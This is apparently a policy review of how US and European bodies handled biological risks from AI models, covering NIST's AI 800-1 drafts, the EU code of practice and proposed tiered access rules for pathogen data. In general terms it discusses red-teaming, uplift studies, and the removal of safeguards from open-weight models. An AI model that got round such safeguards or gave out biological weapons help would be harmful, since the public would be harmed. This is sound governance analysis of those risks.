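Anyone who tests thoroughly for a dangerous ability learns which models have it and how to bring it out. EBRC warned that the results could show people how to get round a model's safeguards. It proposed restricting access to detailed methods, test sets and results, and giving developers time to fix a weakness before anyone publicised it.

The Center for Health Security was more worried. Red-teaming a language model, which means trying to make it misbehave, mostly brings out existing information. With a biological model, testers might produce a new harmful design. To find out whether the design worked, they would need either software that an attacker could use to improve it or experiments that might create what it describes. Other countries might also mistake the US government's involvement for weapons work.

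The centre therefore recommended proxy tests, such as checking whether a model's designs make a harmless microbe more transmissible. Small teams of vetted specialists would do any red-teaming and would focus on whether safeguards hold. The centre saw no point in such red-teaming once a developer had released a model's weights, because nobody could then fix the weaknesses it found.

Proxy tests partly conflict with another of EBRC's requests, that officials favour tests whose scores correlate well with laboratory results. EBRC complained that scores on existing tests did not. Testing with a harmless microbe is safer and can supply laboratory results, but somebody still has to judge whether they would hold for a dangerous one.

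Keeping tests secret also makes it harder for outsiders to check them. The Center for Health Security noted that people had criticised earlier US reviews of risky pathogen research because officials did not disclose how the reviews worked or who took part. It suggested that AISI publish some of the information and give selected outside experts secure access to the rest. EBRC wanted regular reports on what outside experts had contributed and whether the tests had led developers to change their safeguards. Such reports could be useful without revealing anything about the tests.

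### Models used together

EBRC pointed out that two tools might each pass a safety test and still be dangerous when used together. Researchers already chain design tools to get better results. EBRC wanted tests that compare the risk of a combination with the risks of its parts.

Nobody could test every new model in combination with hundreds of others. The Center for Health Security suggested research into which combinations could produce a capability of concern, so that evaluators could ignore the rest. It also wanted online platforms that host many tools to check who their users are. A platform might then notice one user working through a series of models that matched the steps towards a weapon.

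The Frontier Model Forum reported that few people had worked through threat scenarios for models used in combination. It asked for specialists with laboratory experience to help with this work, because someone with several models may be held back by different obstacles than someone with one. It also said that a language model might help someone extract a biological model that its owners had restricted.

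Automated laboratories complicate matters further because their software can carry out experiments as well as design them. CSET suggested measuring how many steps of an experiment such a system completes and whether users can get round its safeguards. EBRC said opinions were divided on how much to worry about these laboratories, and asked for research on what they can do now and how soon that might change.

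### Who should do the testing

A university group that builds a biological model has little reason to test it for danger. Its members may know little about biosecurity and may fear that a bad result would stigmatise their work. The Center for Health Security concluded that government or independent evaluators would have to supply the tests, the expertise and the computing power. Testing only the biggest models would not be enough, because a small model with one unusual ability might be more dangerous.

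The centre did not expect the government to test every model itself. It suggested that AISI could publish advice on choosing evaluators, as NIST already does for small businesses choosing cybersecurity contractors. Research grants could include money reserved for developers to spend on testing. Under the simplest version, AISI would not check whether evaluators followed its guidance, so the centre preferred a formal system of approved evaluators if AISI had the power to create one.

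EBRC also favoured external evaluators, because some developers might rush testing to release their tools sooner. To reassure companies that did not want to hand over code or data, it asked AISI to build secure environments where evaluators could test a model without exposing its owner's intellectual property.

All of this depends on developers of biological models taking part. AISI had a consortium of outside organisations with a task force on chemical and biological misuse, but the Center for Health Security observed that these developers had largely been absent from it. EBRC suggested that AISI staff go to chemistry and biology conferences, which seems a sensible way to reach university groups that do not follow AI policy.

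### Thresholds, and who would look at models near them

Pannu and colleagues, like the National Academies committee after them, wanted scientists to agree in advance on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that would trigger extra testing or protection. One of Anthropic's early thresholds for its language models applied when people without expert knowledge scored at least 25% higher on a set of weapons-related questions with the model than with Google alone. Nobody had set a comparable threshold for biological models.

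Until somebody did, the Center for Health Security proposed that three kinds of biological model should get extra scrutiny:

- models whose developers claim a capability of concern
- models trained on highly sensitive biological data, such as data on what makes a potential pandemic pathogen spread
- models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations, a figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

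The centre included the first two because a computing limit alone would miss small models trained on dangerous data. It acknowledged that the limit would need regular revision as chips and algorithms improved. It did not discuss the weakness of relying on developers' claims, which is that developers can claim less to avoid scrutiny.

EBRC supported thresholds but doubted that anyone could set them well. It wrote that the approach depends on being able to "effectively predict harmful capabilities, which can be challenging". A precise description of a dangerous ability could also help an attacker, while a vague one would leave developers unsure what to test. EBRC hoped for something in between but gave no example.

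A model's abilities can also change after testing, so one that is below a threshold at release might later exceed it. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within weeks other researchers had trained the released model further on such viruses. The Center for Health Security therefore wanted guidelines to cover models that somebody could readily modify to gain a capability of concern.

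Even imperfect thresholds have advantages over the alternatives. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) expected the vast majority of biological models to fall outside its restrictions, whereas case-by-case judgement would leave every developer uncertain. Waiting for clear evidence of harm would be risky because nobody can recall openly released weights. The centre also told policymakers that the present risks were low but would grow as AI improved. ASM told NIH something similar a few months later, but the centre saw it as a reason to prepare.

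EBRC suggested that a panel of AI researchers and biosecurity experts review applications for public money to build models that might reach a threshold. The panel could recommend safer design features, particular tests or other protections. Developers could publish a description of these measures with the model, so that others could learn from them and see the reasons for any limits on access.

The Center for Health Security proposed a stricter version, modelled on the 2024 US policy for risky pathogen research. Before building a model, a developer would submit an analysis of its risks and benefits to a review body at the developer's institution and the funding agency. The review body could refuse approval, and the centre wanted the system to cover privately funded developers too.

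Under both proposals, reviewers would judge a model before it exists, which is the kind of prediction EBRC found doubtful. A mistaken prediction would do less harm under EBRC's plan, since its panel would only make recommendations. But the plan would miss more models, because companies that pay for their own would never come before the panel.

### What the US government did next

AISI had little time to act on the replies. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, seven weeks after the deadline, including the official computing threshold that the Center for Health Security had used. In June the Commerce Department replaced AISI with CAISI.

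Neither body appears to have published a summary of the replies or guidance specifically for biological models. NIST published a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of general-purpose models in January 2025, but in March EBRC was still asking for work on the particular risks of specialised tools. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, gave CAISI a leading role in testing for national security risks, but that role concerned frontier AI systems.

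The advice came early enough to have influenced policy, but there is no rule or guidance that could show whether it did. NIST had promised to consider the replies and publish them, and no official document seems to credit any of them with influencing a decision. The advice also had no powerful ally. Heads of AI and DNA companies later campaigned for screening of DNA orders, whereas the Frontier Model Forum asked AISI only for shared norms for reporting test results and for research on biological models. Some influence may not be public, because EBRC and the Center for Health Security both advised against publishing detailed tests.

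Europe had not filled the gap either, judging by the title of an article in the Center for Health Security's November 2025 publications list, *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law — For Now*.

In testimony to Congress on 17 December 2025, the centre asked for CAISI to have authority over a narrow class of models. Its 2024 reply had mostly requested guidance, tools and a forum for sharing information, though it had acknowledged that developers would need a push from regulators or funders. Congress does not appear to have given CAISI that authority.

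### The recommendations launched in Geneva

Five days before the testimony, the centre had helped present similar ideas to an international audience. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 proposals. INHR, which is registered in the United States and has a branch in Geneva, developed them through a dialogue it runs with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Retired generals, diplomats and technical experts from countries including the United States and China take part. They mainly discuss military AI, but in May 2024 they set up a working group on biology.

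Fourteen organisations endorsed the December 2025 text, including INHR's own Geneva branch, but none was a learned society. The American endorsers were the Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks and Sentinel Bio. The Chinese endorsers were Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Horizon Insights Center, a plant science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, which also works in Singapore. The others were the United Services Institution of India, St Petersburg State University, the Swiss-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, Ailurus in Britain, Alethia in Poland, and CECIDE, which works in Guinea and Switzerland.

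The list of endorsers has changed at least once. An undated copy of INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* has 15 endorsers, including Pour Demain (Belgium and Switzerland) and AI Safety Asia (Hong Kong), but not St Petersburg State University.

INHR and its partners made many of the same recommendations that the Center for Health Security had made to AISI. They asked governments to deal first with abilities that could lead to global harm, set standards for pre-release testing, and consider reviewing biological models before anyone develops them. They said government testers should avoid experiments that could create something dangerous, using safe proxies if necessary, and should examine AI models, robots and other tools as a connected system.

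The resemblance is not surprising, because the centre endorsed the text and co-sponsored its launch, according to the invitation to the event, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025). Anita Cicero, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on capabilities of concern, was a speaker. The fourteen endorsements are therefore not all independent, but they do show that institutions in China, India and Russia were willing to support an approach that an American centre had recommended to its own government.

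Most of the wording is cautious. INHR asked governments to "consider the utility" of mandates where competition keeps companies from adopting good practices voluntarily. It was firmer about the most dangerous abilities, for which it wanted governments to require regular tests. Participants joined the working group as individuals, and the text does not necessarily reflect all their views. The Center for a New American Security helped draft the text but, as a matter of policy, does not endorse such documents.

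The launch took place at the United Nations in Geneva on 12 December 2025. On the same day, a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, ended its session having failed to adopt a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). INHR proposed, among other things, that the treaty's members consider a way to get expert scientific advice on the risks from AI and other new technologies.

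The members had agreed in 2022 to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, so INHR was supporting an existing plan. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that the design of an advisory mechanism was still under discussion when experts met on 20 and 21 August 2026, alongside another session of the working group.

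## Guidance and codes of practice for general-purpose AI models

Officials in Washington and Brussels have written much more about general-purpose models than about specialised biological ones. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told NIST to write guidelines for AI developers, especially those building "dual-use foundation models". These are very large models with many uses, some of which could seriously threaten security or public health. He also told NIST to find ways to test AI for harmful abilities, including in biology. On 21 December 2023, NIST asked the public for advice on these and other tasks under the order.

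### Early advice on what to test

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) replied to NIST on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on 2 February, in *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments*. They wanted NIST to deal with pandemics first because it had little time to write its guidelines, and because a virus that passes easily between people can spread beyond anyone's control, whereas anthrax generally cannot.

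Evaluators need different tests for whether a model helps someone recreate an extinct virus and whether it helps them create a new one. Scientists have already published the complete genetic sequences of extinct pandemic viruses, so an evaluator needs to know whether the model makes it easier to turn a sequence into a live virus. For a new virus, the evaluator also needs to know whether the model supplies a sequence that nobody had before. In both cases, the centre wanted NIST to compare the model with other public sources, because a model that only repeats textbook information adds little danger.

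The centre also asked for advice on what developers should do after a worrying result. If a model would reveal how to make a new or more dangerous pandemic pathogen, the centre thought its developer should not release it until they had changed it or added protections that further training could not remove. That condition is hard to meet for models with open weights, because researchers had already removed the safeguards from such models at little expense.

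The centre did not think every dangerous ability should stop a model's release, since vaccine developers might need some of the same tools. In those cases, it said, NIST should explain how to limit who could use the model. It also conceded that, based on public evidence, the chatbots of the time might not yet help anyone plan a biological attack.

SecureBio wrote more about how to run the tests. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan recommended that red-teamers imitate many kinds of attacker, in exercises structured enough to repeat on a large scale but with room for testers to improvise. Structure and improvisation conflict somewhat, because a fixed script makes models easy to compare but tests only for what its writers thought of. SecureBio also wanted tests before release, checks on customers' identities, and specific guidelines for biological design tools.

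### The first draft

NIST produced two documents that dealt with biological misuse of general-purpose models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) commented in June on the draft of one, a risk profile for generative AI. NIST published the final profile on 26 July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It released the first draft of the other, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as AI 800-1, on the same day.

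NIST's AI Safety Institute set out seven voluntary objectives in AI 800-1. A company would list the people who might misuse its model and what they might do with it. Before building the model, it would estimate the model's abilities by comparing it with existing models, and decide how much risk would be unacceptable. It would then protect the model from theft, test it, add safeguards, watch for misuse after release and tell others how it had done all this.

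The draft's opening sections mentioned biological weapons only as an example, alongside cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent, and there was no appendix on biology. Officials acknowledged that information about biological weapons might be closely guarded and that AI companies might lack the experts to judge the risk. The draft called for companies to list threats, but a company without such experts would not have learned from it which threats to include.

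In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), sent on 9 September, the centre made four main requests:

- apply the guidance to the largest biological models
- add a section on those models, or mark where the general advice did not fit them
- put pandemic risks first
- cover accidents as well as deliberate misuse, or say in the title that the guidance did not.

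The centre based its first request on the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or could easily be modified to do so. The centre checked the protein model ESM3 against these conditions. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 2.78 billion proteins.

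The data and size conditions are straightforward, but the last two are debatable. ESM3 works across many kinds of biology, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that biology is a single context. On danger, the centre pointed out that the developers had removed viral sequences from the open version's training data, which suggested they saw a risk. It admitted that no public study had measured how much such models increase the risk of misuse.

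The size condition also works against the centre's purpose. The version of ESM3 that anyone can download and retrain is based on the smallest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, well below the threshold. The guidance would have covered the large model, which the company could still control, but probably not the downloadable one.

The centre raised an unusual concern about accidents. It feared that developers who read the guidance might feel they had to prove a worrying result was real, and might commission dangerous laboratory experiments to do so. The guidance could then lead to some of the work NIST wanted to prevent. The centre therefore recommended using harmless substitutes in such experiments.

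SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, asked NIST to recognise that no one could yet measure misuse risk well. It wanted NIST to provide technical guidance where it existed and to label practices without such guidance "aspirational".

### What NIST added in January 2025

The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published on 15 January 2025, included a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The appendix gave companies detail that the first draft lacked.

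In the appendix, NIST first described three kinds of attacker that did not work for a state: an organised violent group with some money, a lone scientist with advanced training, and a person or small group with little expertise. A company would consider which obstacles its model might remove for each. Some are technical, such as not knowing how to rescue a failed experiment. Others are practical, such as obtaining equipment, which a model can help with less. NIST also included motivation, since someone who had thought a weapon impossible to make might try if a chatbot made the work look manageable.

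Companies would decide which scenarios to study closely by weighing how severe the harm could be, how much the model added to what the attacker could already do, and how likely it was to remove the obstacle the attacker faced. NIST suggested that severity might matter most for agents that spread from person to person. It offered companies help from government agencies, which know more about real attackers and past incidents.

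NIST then described four kinds of test:

- automated sets of hundreds or thousands of questions
- requests for help with a specific task, such as writing a laboratory protocol
- sessions in which specialists question the model and judge its answers
- uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model.

It considered uplift studies generally the most reliable of these, and advised that they have enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, allow several attempts at each task, and look closely at the best performers, because a few very successful people could be dangerous even if average performance barely improved. The later trial by Hong and colleagues had too few participants to rule out a worrying effect.

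A company that could not afford such a study could compare its model with one that had already gone through laboratory trials, by giving both models the same written questions. A much lower score would suggest that its own model was a manageable risk. This saves money and avoids dangerous experiments, but it works only if the earlier trials were good and written scores reflect laboratory performance.

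To set safeguards, NIST sorted model abilities by how much legitimate use they have. General help with reading scientific literature might require only a basic identity check and some monitoring, while detailed laboratory help might also require proof that the user belonged to an institution. NIST put advice on spreading an agent or evading DNA screening in the most restricted group. It also described leaving data on viruses and toxins out of training, but warned that a model might infer the missing knowledge from related biology and that the gap could hamper legitimate researchers.

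NIST used mild wording throughout, writing that organisations "can" do most of these things. It set no score or capability level at which a company should withhold a model.

### Whose advice the second draft reflects

The centre's September comment came four months before the second draft, so it could have influenced the changes. The changes partly match what the centre asked for.

| Center for Health Security's request, September 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
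|---|---|
| Cover the largest biological models | Same definition as before; the appendix leaves out chemical and biological models |
| Add a section on biological models, or mark where advice does not fit them | No section; a remark that they usually need other kinds of measurement |
| Put pandemic risks first | Agents that spread between people treated as especially serious, but no firm order of priority |
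| Cover accidents, or change the title | Main text still excludes accidents; the appendix suggests that companies may consider them |
| Use harmless substitutes in laboratory tests of biological models | Harmless substitutes suggested for tests of laboratory help from general-purpose models |
| Cite the centre's paper on which abilities to test for | Not cited in the appendix |

NIST said in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its announcement of the second draft, that it had incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It also described changes based on the first round of comments in a Federal Register notice. Most other consultations were followed by silence, so this is firmer evidence that officials listened, but NIST did not say in the announcement whose comments led to which change.

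Judging by the appendix's notes, NIST drew on other advisers. It cited a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, when it suggested adapting the rules for dual-use research to AI. Elsewhere it cited RAND, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Department of Homeland Security. It did not cite the Johns Hopkins centre, SecureBio or EBRC. The notes are an imperfect record of influence, since officials may take an idea from a letter and cite a published report for it.

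There are also other explanations for the appendix. In October 2024, between the two drafts, President Biden directed the AI Safety Institute, in a national security memorandum, to issue guidance on testing these models and managing their risks. NIST added an appendix on cyberattacks at the same time as the one on biology, which suggests a general decision to give more detail on the most serious threats. Industry had also asked for more technical detail.

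Other commenters thought they had influenced the draft. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes technology companies and universities, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. These claims may all be partly true, because 70 experts reading the same draft will often ask for the same changes.

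SecureBio's request for identity checks has a counterpart in NIST's advice on access, and its call for a range of attackers resembles the three profiles, but both ideas were common by then. The clearest result is that NIST left biological design tools out of both drafts of AI 800-1, although SecureBio and the Center for Health Security had wanted them covered since early 2024.

### The second round of comments

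Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) replied for the Center for Health Security on 15 March in *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They praised the new appendix but noted that NIST had named the design of new agents as a major threat while excluding the specialised models most likely to produce such designs. They asked again for the guidance to cover the largest biological models, and suggested that NIST refer readers to any guidance that came out of its separate request for information on biological models.

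Hanke and colleagues' most useful new proposal was a way to test safeguards. NIST had asked companies to record how each safeguard would reduce risk, but companies had no good way to find out. Hanke and colleagues suggested that an uplift study could include groups using versions of the same model with different levels of protection. If people with the protected version did no better than people with only the internet, that would show the safeguard worked. The drawback is that each added group requires more participants, and uplift studies are already hard to make large enough.

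The centre also wanted more emphasis on language models that help people operate biological models, and stronger security for sensitive test results. On dangerous experiments, NIST had written that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use harmless substitutes. The centre objected to this reasoning and wanted NIST to recommend plainly against testing whether a model can help make a real pathogen that spreads.

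The centre again raised extinct viruses, asking NIST to mention smallpox and extinct strains of influenza in its text on known agents that could start a pandemic. The sequences and many of the methods already exist, so a person would not need a specialised biological model to recreate these viruses, and an ordinary language model could help.

In its March reply, EBRC supported the update and asked for work on specialised design tools and for safeguards that would prevent misuse without blocking innovation. According to HDIAC, a US defence information centre, NIST had signed a two-year research agreement with EBRC to develop screening and safety tools for synthetic DNA. EBRC staff therefore had regular contact with NIST, so the letter is a poor guide to how much influence EBRC had. On biological tools, EBRC asked for much the same as the Center for Health Security and had no more success.

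### A draft without a final version

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order five days after the second draft appeared. That did not automatically end the work, because NIST had also based the guidelines on the National AI Initiative Act, a statute, and on the October 2024 memorandum. Officials left the comment period open until 15 March 2025 as planned.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, recorded the end of the comment period as the latest event. Companies can still follow the second draft, and its advice on uplift studies remains useful. But it is only a draft, and nobody can tell which of the March comments NIST would have accepted.

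### How Europe wrote its code

The European Union's code of practice, which accompanies the AI Act of 2024, reached a final text. The European Commission's AI Office began drafting it in September 2024 with a meeting of nearly a thousand participants.

The chairs led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical measures to reduce risks, and how companies govern themselves. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025. Model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The final text came out on 10 July 2025.

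The code's safety and security chapter covers biological weapons. It applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm that a model helps cause; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first covers accidents as well as attacks, which the Center for Health Security had wanted from NIST. It includes making weapons easier for more people to obtain and the worst attacks more damaging.

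Before release, a company must gather evidence about the model for each risk, run tests such as red-teaming or uplift studies, and work out how harm could occur. It must also define levels of risk in advance, place the model on that scale and decide whether the result is acceptable. It must normally use independent evaluators, though the code allows exceptions, for instance when a company has looked for qualified ones and found none. The company then reports all this to the AI Office.

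These steps resemble NIST's, and both leave the company to set its own limits. The European chairs did not set a level of biological ability that would block a release, so two companies could get similar test results for similar models and make different decisions. The main difference is that a signatory has to explain its decision to a regulator that can enforce the Act, while an American company could ignore NIST's draft without consequence.

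### Few biologists in the European record

Scientific societies and biosecurity centres are much harder to find in the public record of the code than in the American consultations. The AI Office does not appear to have published participants' individual comments, so a society could have taken part without appearing in that record. The drafters had some knowledge of biomedicine, since Matthias Samwald, one of the chairs of the working group on risk assessment, came from the Medical University of Vienna.

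The Center for Health Security, which wrote to NIST repeatedly, lists no submission on the code among its policy documents. All the official requests it lists there came from American bodies. Learned societies had even less reason to join, because most of the drafting concerned copyright, transparency and company procedures, and biological risk was one item in one chapter.

There is little sign that the code's biological content depended on advice from scientific societies and biosecurity centres. Before the working groups first met, lawmakers had adopted the AI Act, whose preamble named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the danger that AI makes weapons easier to develop. The chairs included the subject in their first draft. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI also had their own thresholds for biological risk, so the leading companies could accept a duty to test for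 it without much change to what they did.

Advice from biologists could have influenced details such as which tests count as good enough, but no one can trace those details to a particular organisation from the public record. A society that wants credit for its work on such a code would have to publish its own comments.

### Whether the AI Act covers biological models

On 3 November 2025 the Center for Health Security listed an article, *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law — For Now*. The complaint in its title resembles the one the centre had made about AI 800-1, and the wording of the Act shows how the gap arises.

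The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A protein model might predict structures, suggest mutations and design new molecules, but it is unclear whether these are distinct tasks or variations on one. The same question arose with ESM3 under the American definition.

The Commission had published guidelines in July 2025 on which models the duties cover. As a rule of thumb, it counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that produces only protein or DNA sequences does not meet the second condition. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, which probably covers many university projects.

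An annex to the Act supports the other side of the argument. It lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and one of its examples is a model that takes in or produces biological sequences. Lawmakers evidently thought such models might fall within the Act. The Commission's rule of thumb is only indicative, so officials could revise it without a new law.

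Including biological models would have a limited effect, however. Training the largest ESM3 model took roughly 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its developer would have to give the Commission documentation and a copyright policy, but would not have to run biosecurity tests unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. To require such tests, officials would have to use that power or lower the threshold for models trained on biological data, as the Center for Health Security had proposed in the United States.

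The case for leaving biological models out of the code is mostly practical. The code's drafters had in mind a handful of companies with large safety teams. A university group that releases a protein model could not commission outside evaluators, and most such models pose little danger. The centre accepted much of this in its advice to American officials, and wanted extra scrutiny for only a few models. But the AI Act's definition depends on how general a model is, and a small model trained on data about how viruses spread could be both very narrow and very dangerous.

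## Restricting biological data and access to models

Rules written for large or general models might not cover a small model trained on data about how viruses spread. Governments could instead control who gets the data or who can use the model. Biologists disagree about both, most sharply about data, because many see open sharing as part of good science.

Governments heard three different views on restricting biological data. In December 2024 EBRC told AISI that controlling access to public datasets was probably not feasible. In July 2025 ASM suggested that NIH consider managed access to biological data for "trusted actors". In February 2026 researchers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and other institutions proposed detailed rules for new data on dangerous viruses.

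### Why EBRC doubted that data controls would work

AISI had asked how scientists should handle datasets that could make AI models more harmful. EBRC answered that academic researchers value openness and often work with colleagues at other institutions, so controls on publicly developed data would require a cultural change among scientists around the world. It could imagine controls on private data or data from national laboratories, but even then it saw no effective way to stop other researchers from trying to reproduce a dataset.

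EBRC also expected the controls to have drawbacks. The same data can train harmful and useful models, so a restriction would probably hold back useful ones too, and some groups would waste effort regenerating data they could not obtain. EBRC did not quantify these drawbacks. It reported that experts had mixed views on leaving risky data out of training. Some models may perform just as well without it, but where data are scarce, a model may do worse on cases unlike its training examples.

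EBRC wanted the people who maintain shared datasets to document them fully and provide ways to sort them by level of dual-use risk. The 2026 proposal starts from a similar idea, but EBRC attached no access rules to the levels.

### AlphaFold 3 and ESM3

EBRC described what happened when Google DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3. The company had released earlier versions of the model openly, but it offered this one only through an online service with a limit of ten submissions a day. Many academics protested that reviewers could not check the work properly and that the decision went against open science. DeepMind then released the code for running the model for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights.

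The protest won academics much more access, but DeepMind still decides who receives the weights. The protest is an imperfect guide to how scientists would react to biosecurity rules. EBRC listed the restrictions as security measures, but the ban on commercial use suggests DeepMind was also protecting its business. Scientists might accept a limit more readily if an independent body set it for a stated safety reason.

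ESM3's developers trained the model in three sizes, released the smallest publicly and made the larger ones available on request. EBRC mentioned no protest over ESM3, perhaps because scientists could examine an open version from the start. EBRC concluded from such cases that the community wants openness, with some form of identity check for the more powerful models.

Protein designers took a similar position in an open letter that The Decoder reported on. They emphasised scientific freedom but accepted restrictions on AI systems with unresolved risks. They considered the manufacture of synthetic DNA a key checkpoint.

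Biosecurity groups have further developed the idea of graded access to models. In January 2026, Carter and Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative published a framework that ties access to a tool's level of risk, according to the University of Virginia blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). The same month, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, summarised a discussion among more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. The federation suggested that AI developers could grade access to biological capabilities by risk, keep logs and look for unusual behaviour.

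Participants in that discussion thought access controls on models were necessary but insufficient, and several preferred measures outside the model, such as screening DNA orders. The federation offered its policy options for discussion and did not claim that participants endorsed them. None of the options would restrict data, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the event, raised the danger of some datasets in a background paper for the meeting. He warned that one country's restrictions might achieve little if adversaries could get the same data or models elsewhere.

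Some developers have also left viral data out of training, but this has been only partly effective. The 2026 proposal would therefore control the data before any developer receives them.

### What the 2026 proposal would restrict

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, called on governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. Thomas Inglesby, director of the Center for Health Security, was a co-author. An overlapping group, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), described the tiers and institutions in more detail in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

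News reports overstated the support for these rules. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) and Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) both reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the abstract in *Science*, those researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal, written after a February 2025 meeting that marked 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on principles for early genetic engineering. Four of the *Science* article's twelve authors had joined the appeal.

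Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that the meeting produced 27 such appeals, each endorsed by at least a tenth of attendees. The appeal on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* by Bromberg, Altman, Imperiale and colleagues (2025), included the idea of "data access levels", which Rice describes as a way of ranking AI models by risk. Bromberg and colleagues cautioned that many possible safeguards did not yet exist or had not been adequately tested. The hundred researchers therefore supported controls in principle, several months before anyone published the detailed rules.

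Bloomfield and Berke's group sorts data by what an AI model could learn from them. There are five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Users with managed access, under logging and download limits |
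| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Users with an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance, under the closest monitoring |

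The names are modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the scales do not correspond. An experiment in a low-security laboratory could produce data at a high BDL.

For the top two levels, researchers would mostly work inside a "trusted research environment". Approved users send their code to the data, run it on isolated computers, and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Researchers who trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take its weights out. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters or help from big cloud companies.

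The rules would apply only to newly created data, so data that is already public would stay public. Governments would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, and would review the tiers regularly.

### Who would decide

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules specifying which virus families, kinds of measurement and amounts of data fall into each level.

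A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

Bloomfield and colleagues based much of their proposal on complaints about NIH. Its committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and researchers find it difficult or impossible to appeal. NIH also funds many of the scientists it oversees, so the group thought it was poorly placed to judge them impartially. The proposed rules would also bind privately funded laboratories, so they would need legislation. If Congress was slow to act, the group wanted NIH to issue a first version for its own grantees.

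Small laboratories could not afford to build secure environments, so Congress would pay for a shared one and users would contribute through fees. The *Science* paper also recommended that governments make sure the rules did not shut out researchers from poorer institutions or countries. Requiring accredited identities could easily have that effect, because rich universities already have offices to handle the paperwork.

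### How narrow are the restrictions?

Pannu, of the Center for Health Security, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". According to both papers, nearly all data would stay open. But BDL-1 could include any new genetic sequence from a virus that infects animals or plants. Read literally, that covers the ordinary sequences that public health laboratories and plant scientists share every day. The controls at that level are light, but they would end anonymous downloading, which is the cultural change that EBRC thought unlikely.

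The group also criticised older US research rules as vague for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but its own levels use the same phrase. It acknowledges that the definitions need work and leaves it to the board to make them objective, so it is not yet clear exactly what the proposal would restrict.

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blogger asked how the rules would have worked in early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, researchers around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech chose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions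 before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

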